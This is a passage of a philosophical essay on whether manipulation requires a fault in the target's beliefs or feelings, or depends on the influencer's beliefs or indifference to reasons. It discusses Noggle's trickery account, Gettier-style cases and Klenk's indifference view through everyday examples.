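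Gorin expects some readers to deny that the doctor manipulates the depressed patient. He suspects they deny it because they assume manipulation is always wrong and can see that the doctor does nothing wrong. That may well explain some of the resistance, but other readers may agree with Noggle that this kind of help is counselling.

The same question arises for Tonya, in an example from the Encyclopedia. She has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but now feels tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her to her decision. The entry suggests that this may be justified on balance, though a non-manipulative way would be better. If Tonya still thinks she should stay away, her desire to do so is good on both standards. If she now thinks she should return, her desire to stay away is still for something worth wanting, but it conflicts with her present judgement.

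The example stipulates that Irving's tactic is manipulative but doesn't describe the tactic. If he invents a story about the partner, Tonya acquires a false belief. If he makes her doubt her memory, she forms a mistaken view of her own reliability. Either would be a faulty state, so he could count as manipulating her on the objective version too. If he vividly reminds her of the worst night of the relationship, she may end up with only true beliefs and fitting fear, but then he looks like Noggle's speaker, and it is no longer obvious that he is manipulating her.

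The critic may be able to avoid this difficulty with a case of pressure. Suppose Irving sulks whenever Tonya mentions going back, and she stays away partly to avoid the sulking. She needn't believe anything false, and she isn't acting against her better judgement. Many people would still call the sulking manipulative. A defender could say, as Noggle does about Hansel, that the sulking gives Irving's wishes too much weight in her decision. That is plausible, but it locates the fault in what Tonya attends to and not in her desire to stay away.

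### Do disputed standards help the defender?

In the belief cases, everyone understands what a critic means by stipulating that the target's belief is true. It is much less clear what it means for Leo to feel exactly as guilty as he should. Noggle himself says that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, and he doubts that there is an objective standard for appropriate emotion. Philosophers also disagree about what makes an emotion fitting. Pål-Wallin, in *Affective Engagement*, rejects the idea that emotions fit by representing their objects accurately, and argues that fit depends on the person's own cares and commitments. On that view, how guilty Leo should feel may depend on how much he cares about his family.

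A defender of the trickery account has more ways to find fault with an emotion or a desire than with a belief. The emotion may be too strong or irrelevant to the decision, and a desire that meets one standard may fail another. In that respect, the cases in this section are weaker than those about belief.

But the defender needs these standards too. If there is no fact about how guilty people should feel, a defender of the objective version can't claim that ordinary guilt trips produce too much guilt. If the standards are very exacting, honest people will keep breaching them. For example, someone who sincerely tells a friend how hurt she was may leave him feeling slightly guiltier than he should, but she hasn't manipulated him. Mason allows that a range of strengths may be proportionate. That would avoid counting her as a manipulator, but it would also make it easier for the critic to describe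 a target whose guilt has nothing wrong with it.

The anger case is the least affected by this, because hardly anyone denies that sexist remarks deserve some anger. It seems to me about as strong as Klenk's case of the politician who gives good arguments for protecting the environment. The guilt cases are weaker, since small changes to the story can remove either the fitting guilt or the impression of manipulation. The desire cases are weaker still, because it is easy to see the influence as help when a desire is for something worth wanting and fits what the person thinks best, as with the student who had been meaning to eat better.

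## Is there still a fault in how the belief or feeling was reached?

When a politician's good arguments give voters true beliefs, or another politician's sexist remarks make his opponents justly angry, it is hard to find anything wrong with the belief or the anger. But a defender of the objective version can argue that the target reached the right state in the wrong way, breaking a process norm while meeting every correctness norm. Or they can argue that the target has a false belief about what the influencer is trying to do.

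We can call these the process reply and the motive reply. Both deny premise (2), that nothing is wrong with the state. A defender can use them together, since the objective version requires only one fault in each case.

### Being right by luck

Most philosophers think a person can believe something true, for good reasons, and still not know it. The standard examples are Gettier cases, named after Edmund Gettier, who published two of them in 1963. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His conclusion was true and he had good evidence for it, but he didn't know it.

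Ben is in a similar position when Ana tells him that the shop is shut. He reasons well, because a friend's word is normally a good enough reason to believe something so ordinary. But what Ana says has nothing to do with the shopkeeper's decision to close early. If the shop had been open, she would have said the same thing and Ben would have believed her. So his belief is true and reasonable, but he doesn't know that the shop is shut.

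Philosophers disagree about whether that makes Ben's belief faulty. Some hold that people should believe only what they know, in which case his belief falls short, although nobody could blame him for it. Others ask only that a belief be true and that the believer reasoned well. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there just as well as a guide who knows the way, but that true opinions tend to run away unless something ties them down. Ben's belief led him to a sensible decision, but he might well give it up if he noticed how badly Ana wanted help with the wardrobe.

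So it isn't arbitrary to call Ben's lack of knowledge a fault, but it is less clear that Ana made him worse off in this respect. Before she spoke, he presumably believed falsely that the shop was open, and she replaced that belief with a true one that fell short of knowledge. Noggle's 1996 account requires the manipulator to try to make the target fall further short than the target already does. If the objective version requires the target actually to fall further short, Ben doesn't count as manipulated under it.

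The knowledge standard also makes it harder to tell Ana apart from honest people. Suppose Ben had instead asked Cara, who had misread an old notice and sincerely told him that the shop was shut. He would have had the same luckily true belief, and Cara would have meant him to have it. The objective version already has trouble with honest mistakes, as with the man who sincerely believed his neighbours were in danger. Requiring knowledge extends this trouble to honest people whose mistaken reasons happen to lead them to the truth.

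Whether this standard covers cynical cases depends on how far the target relies on the influencer's word. If voters believe that the environment needs protecting only because Klenk's politician says so, they are right by luck, since she would have said the opposite if the polls had been different. But if they follow her arguments, and the arguments are good, they can come to know the conclusion, just as a student can learn a theorem from a teacher who hates mathematics.

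Some voters are in between, because they follow the argument but can't tell a good argument from a clever bad one. They resemble a driver in another example, who passes through a district full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. Philosophers disagree about whether he knows it is a barn. The voters heard a sound argument, but an unsound one would have convinced them just as easily, and the politician would have been just as willing to use it. A sincere politician's audience may be equally gullible, but she would not have knowingly exploited that.

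This lets the objective theorist distinguish two audiences who heard the same speech. The cynical politician's unreliability is a fact about the voters' situation, whatever she thinks of the belief she is producing. But this only helps the theorist with gullible voters. Voters who would have spotted a bad argument know what the politician taught them, so their case is still a counterexample.

A process norm doesn't help much with emotions either. It can explain what is wrong with the fear of the walker whose rubber snake has been swapped for a real one, because that fear fits by accident. But the politician's opponents heard his sexist remarks themselves and are angry about them, so their anger doesn't fit by accident.

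### Bad reasoning and wrong reasons

Ben reasons properly from a false report, whereas other targets have good information but use it badly. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, uses this difference to distinguish deception, which gives a person's judgement the wrong data, from misleading manipulation, which interferes with how the judgement works. For example, a seller tells buyers nothing untrue but makes a house smell of fresh pine because the smell is known to affect buyers, who then overestimate what the house is worth.

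Suppose instead that a nervous buyer had undervalued the house, and the scent raises her estimate to the market price. Her estimate is now correct, but a pleasant smell isn't evidence of what a house is worth. Her estimate meets correctness norms but was formed in a way that violates a process norm, and the seller plausibly manipulated her.

The process reply is strongest in cases like this. But if we apply Cohen's distinction to Ben, Ana's lie looks like attempted deception, because Ben's judgement works well on what she tells him. The cynical politician doesn't count as a manipulator under the distinction either. Cohen accepts that people can use rational arguments manipulatively, but a listener who correctly follows a sound argument has neither bad data nor impaired judgement.

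Jason Hanna's definition has similar limits. It covers nonrational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ms Jackson's doctor fits this definition because he words the odds to turn her against a treatment that her own values favour. The doctor who words the odds to help a depressed patient probably doesn't fit it, if the patient's deliberation was already going badly and the wording brings it closer to her considered judgement. An objective theorist could accept both verdicts.

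The nervous buyer is harder to classify. An irrelevant influence makes her deliberation worse, but it also cancels out an earlier error and so leads to a better result. To count her as a victim, the defender has to judge deliberation by the quality of its reasoning, not by its result. By that standard, the doctor treating the depressed patient also looks more manipulative, because the wording of the odds is no better as a reason than the smell of pine. Hanna's definition doesn't apply to the cynical politician in any case, because a sound argument isn't a nonrational means.

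On Massimo Renzo's account, even a correct choice can be reached in a faulty way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Manipulators exploit the target's ability to respond to reasons rather than bypass it.

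This naturally describes Bart, who votes for the right candidate because he is fond of donkeys. It also fits a student who picks the salad only because it is at eye level. It doesn't obviously fit Ben, who stays at home because the shop is shut, which is a fact and a good reason to stay. A defender could adopt some philosophers' view that people can act on a fact only if they know it, but Renzo's account would then depend on the disputed knowledge standard to cover Ben.

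The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a general difficulty for accounts of this kind: "reason" can mean several things. Bart's vote is reasonable given what he believes about donkeys, but an objective theorist has to say that he still votes for the wrong reason, because donkeys have no bearing on who would make a good president. Some cases are less clear. A doctor may get a vain patient to stop smoking by talking about wrinkles. Wrinkles are a real reason to stop, though a minor one compared with cancer, and few people would say the doctor had manipulated him.

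Klenk has another objection to explaining manipulation by process norms. The cafeteria manager wants students to eat more salad, but he doesn't aim to make them choose it for a bad reason. He would be just as pleased if they chose it after careful thought. Klenk adds that a manager who did have that aim would seem neither more nor less manipulative. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that manipulators intend the bad reasoning, as Renzo seems to. It is less serious for an objective theorist, who requires only that the influence work through bad reasoning.

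On the Mistake Account in Noggle's *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status* (2025), manipulation operates by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. An objective theorist can use this definition if an objective standard decides what counts as a mistake. The definition covers the nervous buyer. It also covers Bart if getting him to apply his odd conviction about donkeys counts as introducing a mistake and not just using one he was already making.

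The account also covers the parent who gives in to a teenager nagging for a phone, provided that her choice is akratic, that is, against her own better judgement. Noggle discusses a psychological tendency that helps explain such choices. People often choose a lesser good over a greater one when they can have the lesser good immediately, which in the parent's case is a quiet evening.

But not everyone who gives in to pressure is weak-willed. Another parent might calmly decide that a quiet evening is worth the price of a phone, and might be right. Klenk's examples include Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. If she believes him, and he means it, eating the lunch is probably sensible, and it is difficult to find a mistake in her choice. Klenk calls this emotional blackmail and considers it clearly manipulative. A defender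 of trickery accounts could reply that the threat is coercion, or that Mark is herding Carola, in Noggle's sense, rather than manipulating her.

### Ten studies, or only six

People can also go wrong in how confident they are. Suppose ten equally good, independent studies test whether a new medicine works. Six favour the medicine and four count against it, and the medicine does in fact work. Assume each favourable study doubles the odds that it works and each unfavourable study halves them. Someone who starts with even odds and reads the six favourable studies will reach odds of 64 to 1. The four unfavourable studies then bring the odds down to 4 to 1, so all ten warrant 80% confidence.

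A saleswoman shows a pharmacist only the six favourable studies out of ten. He reasonably assumes that there are no others, and with odds of 64 to 1 he becomes about 98% confident that the medicine works. His belief is true, but he is much surer of it than he should be. If he recommends a medicine only when he is at least 95% confident that it works, he will recommend this one, although he wouldn't have after reading all ten studies.

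The medicine works, so if we judge his confidence only by how close it comes to the truth, 98% is better than 80%. He hasn't misjudged the six studies he has seen either, since they warrant about 98%. To find fault with his confidence, the defender has to say that it should match all the evidence that was available, including the four studies he knew nothing about. That standard is demanding, but the objective version already counts a false belief as faulty however good the believer's reasons were.

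A subtler saleswoman could avoid making the pharmacist overconfident. If she shows him only two of the ten studies, both favourable, the odds are 4 to 1 and he ends up 80% confident, as he should be. But his confidence depends on which studies she chose. If he later reads the four unfavourable ones, it will fall to 20%, whereas someone who had already read all ten would have no reason to change her mind. A process norm that requires people to rely on a fair sample of the evidence would explain what has gone wrong.

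The same norm applies to Breakey's rational persuader, who withholds accurate information because she thinks it would mislead her listener. He may end up with a true belief and even the right degree of confidence, but he has still relied on a sample she selected to lead him there. The process reply therefore handles these benevolent cases well, unless the listener expects a one-sided presentation.

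Now suppose only six studies exist and all favour the medicine. The saleswoman doesn't care whether it works. She would have hidden any unfavourable studies, but there aren't any, so she shows the pharmacist everything. He becomes about 98% confident, which is what the evidence warrants.

A strict defender might say that he was lucky, because he relied on a saleswoman who would have misled him if she had needed to. That luck is removed if he checks a complete public register and finds the same six studies. He then has all the evidence, has reasoned well, and his belief and confidence are correct. If the saleswoman has still manipulated him into a faulty state, the fault must lie in something he believes about her.

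### Mistaken about the influencer

Bělohrad's *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2019) defends Noggle's theory against Gorin and argues that manipulation always involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, quotes the central claim: "The manipulator always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions." If this is right, and the deception succeeds, the target has at least one false belief, however accurate her other beliefs are.

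Many of our intuitions fit this well. Suppose the politician who is indifferent to the environment says so at every rally. She explains that she took up the cause because voters care about it and will keep her promises because she wants to win again. Then she gives the same good arguments as before. Few people would say she was manipulating anyone, although she chose the arguments purely because they work. This suggests that the original case seemed manipulative largely because the voters were mistaken about her.

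The motive reply also works well for Gorin's Trust Me case. The woman's mistake about the man's honesty isn't incidental, because he is trying to win her trust and she would hardly trust him if she knew his plan. The reply also explains why the planned lie matters so much. If he had only wanted her to like him, she would probably have been much less mistaken about him.

Global Warming is harder, since voters make different assumptions about candidates' motives. Some of Green's supporters presumably think that she believes in her whole platform, and they are wrong. Others may assume that every candidate follows the polls. They are right about how she chose her popular policies, though they may not realise that she chose them to cut emissions. Noggle's common examples of political manipulation include a candidate who deliberately conceals his support for a policy that most voters oppose. If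 Green conceals her plans for emissions, the motive reply applies to these voters too, but only if they have a false belief about her plans rather than simply not having thought about them.

A false belief about someone's motives isn't enough to show that their influence was manipulative. A shop assistant might recommend exactly the right paint because he wants the customer to leave before closing time. If she thinks he is being kind, she is wrong about his motive, but he hasn't manipulated her. So a defender of the trickery account has to add that the mistake must matter in some way.

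One possibility is that the influence would have failed if the target had known the truth. Another is that the manipulator's motive is relevant to what she is deciding. The first can be true without the second. In Gorin's example, James argues against God's existence in the hope of inheriting from Jacques, who might refuse to listen if he knew why James was doing this. The motive has no bearing on whether the arguments are good, though it does bear on whether Jacques should trust James to choose which arguments he hears.

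A voter's situation is different because she is choosing a person as well as a policy. A politician's motives are some evidence of what she will do in office, especially if circumstances change. A voter who wrongly thinks that the politician cares about the environment has made a relevant mistake, even if every argument she accepted was sound. This helps the objective version, but the mistake concerns the politician's character and future conduct, so the reply doesn't show that the politician manipulated anyone into the belief that the environment needs protecting.

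Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, gives a less demanding definition than Bělohrad's. On Whitfield's definition, the manipulator tries to get someone to want or do something other than what he thinks she already wants or intends, using methods that "obscure and render deniable" his intentions. One of Whitfield's examples is a lobbying organisation that prints its marketing material to look like a utility bill. Many recipients will take it for a bill, but one may suspect that it is marketing and open it to make sure. She has no false belief about the sender, who can still deny that the resemblance was intentional.

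Whitfield's definition doesn't require the target to be mistaken, so it can cover more cases than Bělohrad's. For the same reason, it is less useful to an objective theorist, who needs a fault in the target. Deniability is a feature of the influencer's method, and a target can see through a deniable trick completely. Noggle also asks to whom the denial must be plausible, and how plausible. He points out that anyone who plans to do something objectionable, such as steal a car, has a reason to hide it. The fact that manipulators usually hide their intentions therefore doesn't show that hiding them is what makes their behavior manipulative.

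### Manipulators who hide nothing

Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, breaks Bělohrad's argument into two claims and rejects both. The first is that manipulators are never open about their intentions, and the second is that this lack of openness creates false beliefs and so counts as deception.

Cohen gives two examples against the claim about openness. In one, a mother objects to some trivial decision in her adult daughter's private life and asks how her daughter can do this after all the hardship her mother went through to raise her. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing, but it works anyway. In the other, Dan feels lazy and tells John that he finds a maths problem too hard but that John could surely solve it in no time. John knows that he is vulnerable to flattery, but he still does the problem.

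Bělohrad answers that a target may see through a manipulator, but the manipulator can't be fully explicit about what she is doing. Cohen replies that it shouldn't matter whether she puts her intention into words if the target already understands it. He adds that some manipulation works even when it is fully explicit. His example is open-label placebos, which help some patients even though the doctor has told them what the pills are. This second point isn't very persuasive. The mother and daughter are a better example, because many people will doubt that a doctor who explains everything is manipulating the patient.

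Bělohrad also suggests that apparent cases of open manipulation are really coercion. Cohen objects that coercion normally excuses people, whereas a man who has an affair can't escape blame by saying that someone openly seduced him. Drug companies often send attractive sales representatives to visit doctors, who know why they have come. The attention may influence what the doctors prescribe, but it would be absurd to say that it coerces them. Openness also usually leaves the target more in control, so if open flattery were coercive, hidden flattery should be even more coercive.

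These examples seriously weaken Bělohrad's claim that all manipulation involves hidden intentions. They weaken the objective version less, because it doesn't require hidden intentions in every case. The daughter knows what her mother is trying to do, but she still feels guilty about something that is none of her mother's business, so her guilt doesn't fit. That fault is enough for the objective version, and its defender doesn't have to show that she also has a false belief. To refute the objective version, a case of open manipulation must also leave the target without any other fault.

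Cohen gives an example, adapted from Anne Barnhill, that seems to do this. Your partner wants to go on a family camping trip and you don't. The two of you have agreed to decide about trips without the children, but in the middle of the discussion your partner calls out to ask them who wants to go camping, and they cheer. You correctly judge that it is now better to go than to disappoint them.

You know what your partner has done and why. Your concern for the children is fitting, and you aren't acting against your better judgement, so you aren't obviously making a mistake under the Mistake Account either. A defender of the account can say that your partner manipulated the situation and not your mind, since staying at home really would disappoint the children now. Noggle suggests comparing this to the difference between a trap, which closes off options, and a trick, which gets someone to choose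 badly among the options she has. But your partner's method depends on your feelings for your children, and many people will think that your partner manipulated you.

Cohen objects to the other half of Bělohrad's argument on the grounds that keeping one's intentions private isn't normally deception. Shoppers don't deceive a shopkeeper by not saying why they want something. People have an interest in privacy, so they needn't reveal their motives unless there is a promise, a professional duty or a clear expectation that they will.

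In one of Cohen's examples, Nicole needs a shelf and plans to buy one. Then she remembers that her neighbour Isaac, who has felt worthless since his stroke, used to be proud of his carpentry. She tells him she needs a shelf, and he eagerly offers to make it. Isaac thinks she came because she needed his help, but she came to make him feel better. Cohen says she manipulated him, for his own good, but didn't deceive him, because she told the truth about needing a shelf and had no duty to explain the rest.

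Even if that is right, the objective theorist can accept it. She needs Isaac to have a false belief, and Cohen agrees that he has one and that Nicole expected him to form it. His belief is false whether or not we call this deception. Cohen's distinction between misleading people and leaving them in the dark is more troublesome. A voter who has never wondered why a politician talks about the environment doesn't have a false belief about the politician's motives. At most, the voter has failed to attend to something relevant, and a defender can count that as a fault only if those motives are relevant to what the voter is deciding.

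### Is the motive reply circular?

Klenk considers a version of the motive reply on which the voters break a process norm, such as a norm against acting on disingenuous influences. He thinks this is close to viciously circular. If manipulation means getting people to break a norm, and the norm is that they shouldn't let others influence them disingenuously, then manipulation is more or less the attempt to make people break a norm against being manipulated.

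The charge is fair against a norm of that kind. Someone who didn't already know what manipulation was would learn little from hearing that its victims fail to avoid it. But the defender doesn't need the norm, because she can say that the voters falsely believe the politician cares about the environment. Truth is the most basic correctness norm, and we can apply it without knowing anything about manipulation.

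The circularity may return when the defender explains why this false belief matters but the customer's belief about the shop assistant doesn't. The defender can't say that the voters' mistake matters because it hides from them that they are being manipulated. A non-circular answer is that the mistake leads the voters to expect the wrong things of the politician once she is in office, but this answer doesn't apply if she is certain to keep her promises.

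Klenk also presents the defender with a dilemma. If the norm applies to the voters, they could follow it only with full information, which he finds implausible. If it applies to the politician, for example as a duty to have honest intentions, the defender has abandoned the trickery account, because that account is about norms for the target. The first option isn't so bad for an objective theorist, who already thinks that people can have faulty beliefs without being to blame for them. The second would be a much bigger concession, since the fault would no longer be in the target.

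### Which cases are left?

The table shows where each reply finds a fault, assuming that the target's state is otherwise correct.

| Case | A fault in how the target got there? | A false belief about the influencer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben and the closed shop | Yes, if beliefs must amount to knowledge | Yes, he thinks Ana is sincere |
| Trust Me | Not when she follows good arguments or checks his claims | Yes, she thinks he is honest |
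| Global Warming | For voters who just take Green's word | For voters who think she believes in her whole platform |
| Six studies shown out of ten | Yes | Yes, if he thinks the saleswoman is being frank |
| Bart and the donkeys | Yes | Only if he thinks Kelly shares his reason |
| Good arguments from an indifferent politician | Not for voters who can judge the arguments | For voters who think she cares |
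| Deserved anger at a politician's bait | No | For opponents who miss his purpose |
| The camping trip | No | No |

Some of the remaining cases pose little threat to the objective version. If voters know that the politician is indifferent and judge her arguments competently, or if opponents see the bait and speak out anyway, it is doubtful that anyone has manipulated them. These cases seem less like manipulation once the fault is gone, as that version predicts.

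The camping trip is more of a problem, because it still seems manipulative even though nothing is hidden. But it is a case of pressure, which was always hard for trickery accounts to explain, so we learn little from it about manipulation into true beliefs.

The pharmacist who has checked all six studies is a purer test. Suppose he has never thought about whether the saleswoman cares if the medicine works. Then he isn't wrong about her, and her motives aren't relevant because he no longer depends on her for anything. Neither reply shows a fault in him. Anyone who still thinks she manipulated him, because she would have hidden the unfavourable studies if there had been any, has to explain why by pointing to something about her rather than him.

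## Does manipulation depend on what the influencer believes or cares about?

If the saleswoman manipulated the pharmacist who checked all six studies, what makes it manipulation could be what she thinks of the belief she is trying to produce, for example that it is false. Or it could be what she cares about when choosing how to produce it.

### What the influencer takes to be ideal

The influencer-relative version of the trickery account adopts the first suggestion. Noggle gives two arguments for preferring it to the objective version and to a version based on the target's own opinion of what is ideal for her.

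The first argument is a parallel with lying. Ana lied to Ben about the shop even though the shopkeeper closed early, because whether people lie depends on what they believe. Noggle thinks manipulation by direct deception should match lying exactly. Otherwise, he says, people could act manipulatively by telling others what they sincerely take to be true and relevant. They could also tell a sneaky lie, designed to get someone to do what she wouldn't otherwise have done, without being manipulative. He thinks both results are wrong. Since he ties this kind of manipulation to the influencer's beliefs, he treats desires and emotions the same way for symmetry.

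But manipulating can also be compared to deceiving, which, unlike lying, requires success. Nobody has deceived Ben about the shop unless he ends up with a false belief about it. "Manipulate" often works the same way, since saying that Iago manipulated Othello implies that Iago succeeded. So the parallel with lying supports Noggle's account of acting manipulatively, which is what he set out to define, but it doesn't establish when the target has been manipulated.

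Noggle's second argument is that people should be able to tell when they are manipulating someone, since it makes little sense to prohibit manipulation if they can't. Influencers may not know what the target considers ideal, or what is really true or appropriate, but they know what they themselves think. It is much harder for outsiders to tell. To decide whether Smith acts manipulatively in making Jones angry, they would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. Noggle therefore recommends norms that make people feel guilty about their own manipulation, rather than a system of blame or punishment.

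This argument is less convincing than the first. A driver with a faulty speedometer can break the speed limit without knowing it, and we excuse him rather than deny that he was speeding. We could likewise excuse people who had no way of knowing they were leading someone astray. People also don't always know their own minds as well as the argument requires. For example, a man who sulks until he gets his way may tell himself he is just tired.

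Still, the influencer-relative version easily handles lucky cases. Ana acted manipulatively because she was trying to give Ben a belief she took to be false, while Cara did not act manipulatively because she had misread the notice and passed on the same information in good faith. In Noggle's own lucky case, two people are competing for the affection of a third. One is a chemist who annoyingly broods about his work over dinner. His rival mentions a new finding that bears on his research, knowing that it will start him brooding. The chemist may be grateful for the information, which is true and useful to him. On Noggle's account the rival still acts manipulatively, because she means to distract him from what she thinks should concern him at that moment.

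### Sincere racists and anxious fathers

By the same reasoning, sincere people never act manipulatively, however bad their opinions are. Noggle accepts this for the man who frightens his neighbours about an ethnic group, and for children who sulk because they really think their wishes matter more than other people's. In his view, accusing such a child of manipulation makes no more sense than accusing someone of lying when she says something false that she believes.

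Gillian Brock put a further case to Noggle, that of a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion. Noggle answers that an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying, and that the advertiser likewise isn't manipulating. The comparison works if we consider only what each of them wants people to believe. But suppose the preacher gave up arguing and wore his listeners down with sleepless nights and hymns. He still wouldn't be lying, yet many people would now call him manipulative. So a sincere person can apparently still go wrong in how he influences people.

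Klenk quotes an everyday example from Anne Barnhill that makes this consequence harder to accept. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend together, he keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should, for worrying them so much. Janice cancels the trip. On the influencer-relative version, Mike hasn't acted manipulatively, because he considers her guilt appropriate. Yet people who guilt-trip others very often think their targets deserve it, so this version implies that manipulative guilt trips are far rarer than they seem to be.

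Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, points out that Noggle doesn't make clear whether influencers must first try to identify with their targets or take on their role. Werner argues that requiring identification won't make Noggle's account plausible and determinate enough if the validity of the influencer's view of the ideal still makes no difference.

Requiring influencers to identify with their targets would help with Mike. If he tried to see the holiday as Janice sees it, he might realise that she isn't to blame for his nerves. The requirement would help less with the racist, because his mistake is about the ethnic group rather than his neighbours. He may have conscientiously put himself in their place and concluded that he would want someone to warn him. To count him as a manipulator, the account would have to require more than identification, perhaps decent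 evidence.

Requiring more would not bring back the problem of lucky cases, since Ana still aimed at a belief she took to be false. But it would weaken Noggle's second argument, because people who can tell that they have tried to see things from someone else's side often can't tell whether the view they reached is valid. The more validity an account requires, the more it depends on facts outside the influencer's mind.

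### People who aim at what they think correct

Paternalists pose a different problem because they may identify very closely with their targets. Neither Gorin's doctor, who words the odds to help her depressed patient, nor Klenk's cafeteria manager is trying to produce a choice they consider faulty. So neither seems to act manipulatively on the influencer-relative version, although Gorin thinks the doctor does and Klenk is inclined to say the same of the manager.

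The influencer-relative version may still count the doctor as manipulative. She thinks the wording of the odds is no reason to choose either way, yet she intends it to influence the patient. So she is trying to introduce one fault, giving the wording more weight than she thinks it should have, to correct a worse fault in the patient's choice. Breakey's persuader may be doing something similar. If she thinks the facts she withholds are relevant but expects her listener to overrate them, she is moving his belief towards what she considers ideal and his attention away from it. Under Noggle's definition, we ask whether the influencer tries to make the target fall further short of what the influencer considers ideal than he already does. The definition doesn't specify whether to judge each state separately or all of them together. The doctor and the persuader both act manipulatively if we judge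 each state separately, but neither does if we add the states up.

Cynics who believe their own arguments are an even harder case for the influencer-relative version. Klenk says that his politician doesn't care about the environment, but he doesn't say what she thinks of her arguments for protecting it. If she has read the science and thinks the arguments are sound, she is giving voters beliefs she thinks are true, for reasons she thinks are good, and the influencer-relative version can't count those beliefs against her. If she privately thinks the arguments are rubbish, although they are sound, she does act manipulatively on this version. If she has never thought about them, she has no view about what the ideal belief would be, so she isn't trying to make anyone fall short of an ideal.

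She would have given the same speech in all three cases, because she chose it by looking at the polls. If her speech seemed manipulative, it was surely because of how she chose it, not because of an opinion she never consulted. The saleswoman with the six studies is in much the same position, because she doesn't care whether the medicine works.

A trickery theorist could try to widen the account. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, develops Noggle's version and argues that it should also cover manipulation by "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech by people who, unlike liars, don't care whether what they say is true. A wider definition would cover the politician who has no opinion about her arguments. It might even cover the politician who finds them sound, as long as their soundness had nothing to do with why she used them. But then her opinion of the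 belief she is producing no longer matters, and the account is now about how she chooses her means.

### Reasons as levers

Claudia Mills had already hinted at this view. Although she defines manipulation as offering reasons that the manipulator knows to be bad, she also remarked that manipulators are interested in reasons as "causal levers", for what they will make people do rather than what they justify. This remark fits the cynical politician better than her definition does. Noggle separately objects to the definition because many manipulators, such as those who sulk or tempt, aren't trying to persuade anyone and offer no reasons at all.

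The philosopher Marcia Baron describes the manipulator's state of mind more generally. Manipulators intend to get other people to do what they want, and they are reckless about how they do it. In an earlier paper, she treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess. Manipulative people try too hard to influence others, whereas people with the opposite vice wouldn't even try to stop a drunk guest from driving home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that excess alone doesn't distinguish manipulators from people who use coercion, or from someone who keeps offering rational arguments after being told that the arguments are unwelcome. Recklessness about means helps distinguish manipulators from the persistent arguer, who may take great care that his arguments are good.

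Klenk's indifference view makes the idea more precise. As he first defined it, influencers act manipulatively if and only if they meet two conditions:

1. They aim to get the target to do, think or feel something by some method.
2. They disregard whether that method reveals to the target whatever reasons there may be to do, think or feel it.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, restates the second condition to say that the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain the influencer's choice of means. He had earlier called manipulation "careless" influence, but dropped the word because it suggested laziness, and a manipulator may plan every detail. Iago, for example, thinks hard about what will convince Othello but doesn't care whether it is a reason to believe anything.

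For Klenk, a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to act, think or feel as their reasons support, and to do so because they recognise those reasons. An argument can do this, but so can a picture or a display of emotion. So a speaker who describes starving children to show a listener why she should help isn't manipulating her, and Klenk can agree with Noggle about that. They disagree about a fundraiser who gives the same description only for the commission. On the indifference view, she probably acts manipulatively, which some people will find too harsh.

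Klenk likens manipulators to bullshitters rather than liars. He points out that hardly any fraudsters deceive people for the sake of it; they want the money. But this doesn't count against trickery accounts, because people intend their means as well as their ends. A burglar who breaks a window to steal silver breaks it intentionally, even if he doesn't care about breaking it. The politician with the good arguments is a better example for Klenk, since she doesn't need anyone to believe anything false, even as a means.

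### Applying the indifference view

The cynical cases are the easiest. The politician chose her arguments because they would win votes, so it makes no difference whether she thinks they are sound or unsound, or has no opinion. The saleswoman showed the pharmacist all the studies because they would sell the medicine. Both act manipulatively, and we can say so without finding any fault in the voters or the pharmacist.

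Lucky cases are only slightly harder. Ana expected that hearing the shop was shut would keep Ben at home, so she told him it was. The closure did give him a good reason to stay, but she thought it gave him none, so she can't have been trying to reveal a reason to him.

Klenk says the indifference view doesn't answer the further question of whether Ben was manipulated. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk 2022) proposes a separate account of being manipulated. Klenk imagines that Desdemona really has been unfaithful. Othello's belief is then true, but he can still complain that he came to it in a bad way. Klenk concludes that a manipulated state need not be faulty. An injustice, such as the violation of a right, makes a belief or an action manipulated when it explains, in the relevant sense, how that belief or action came about. Ben was entitled to the truth from Ana, or at least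 to what she took to be the truth, and he stayed at home because she violated that entitlement. This fits the complaint he would make if he found out.

The account helps less with the politician's voters. On this account, they were manipulated only if she wronged them, but she gave them sound arguments. Klenk could say that her indifference wronged them, because people are entitled to have anyone who influences them try to show them reasons. But anyone who doubts that she manipulated her voters will doubt that they have this entitlement. The account also makes being manipulated a moral matter, whereas Klenk wants a morally neutral definition of acting manipulatively. If a father permissibly manipulates his toddler into putting on a coat, and does the child no injustice, the account seems to imply that the toddler was not manipulated. Klenk does allow that the injustice may be small.

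Klenk says that benevolent influencers, such as parents and paternalists, often care whether the other person has reasons to do what they want, but not whether their method reveals those reasons. The cafeteria manager believes there are good reasons to eat salad, but he puts it at eye level because students take what they see first. The doctor who rewords the odds does the same sort of thing. On the indifference view, both act manipulatively, although they may be right to. Kelly also seems to act manipulatively, since he appeals to donkeys because that works on Bart. This is slightly at odds with Klenk's uncertainty about whether Kelly manipulated Bart, unless that uncertainty is really about whether Bart was wronged.

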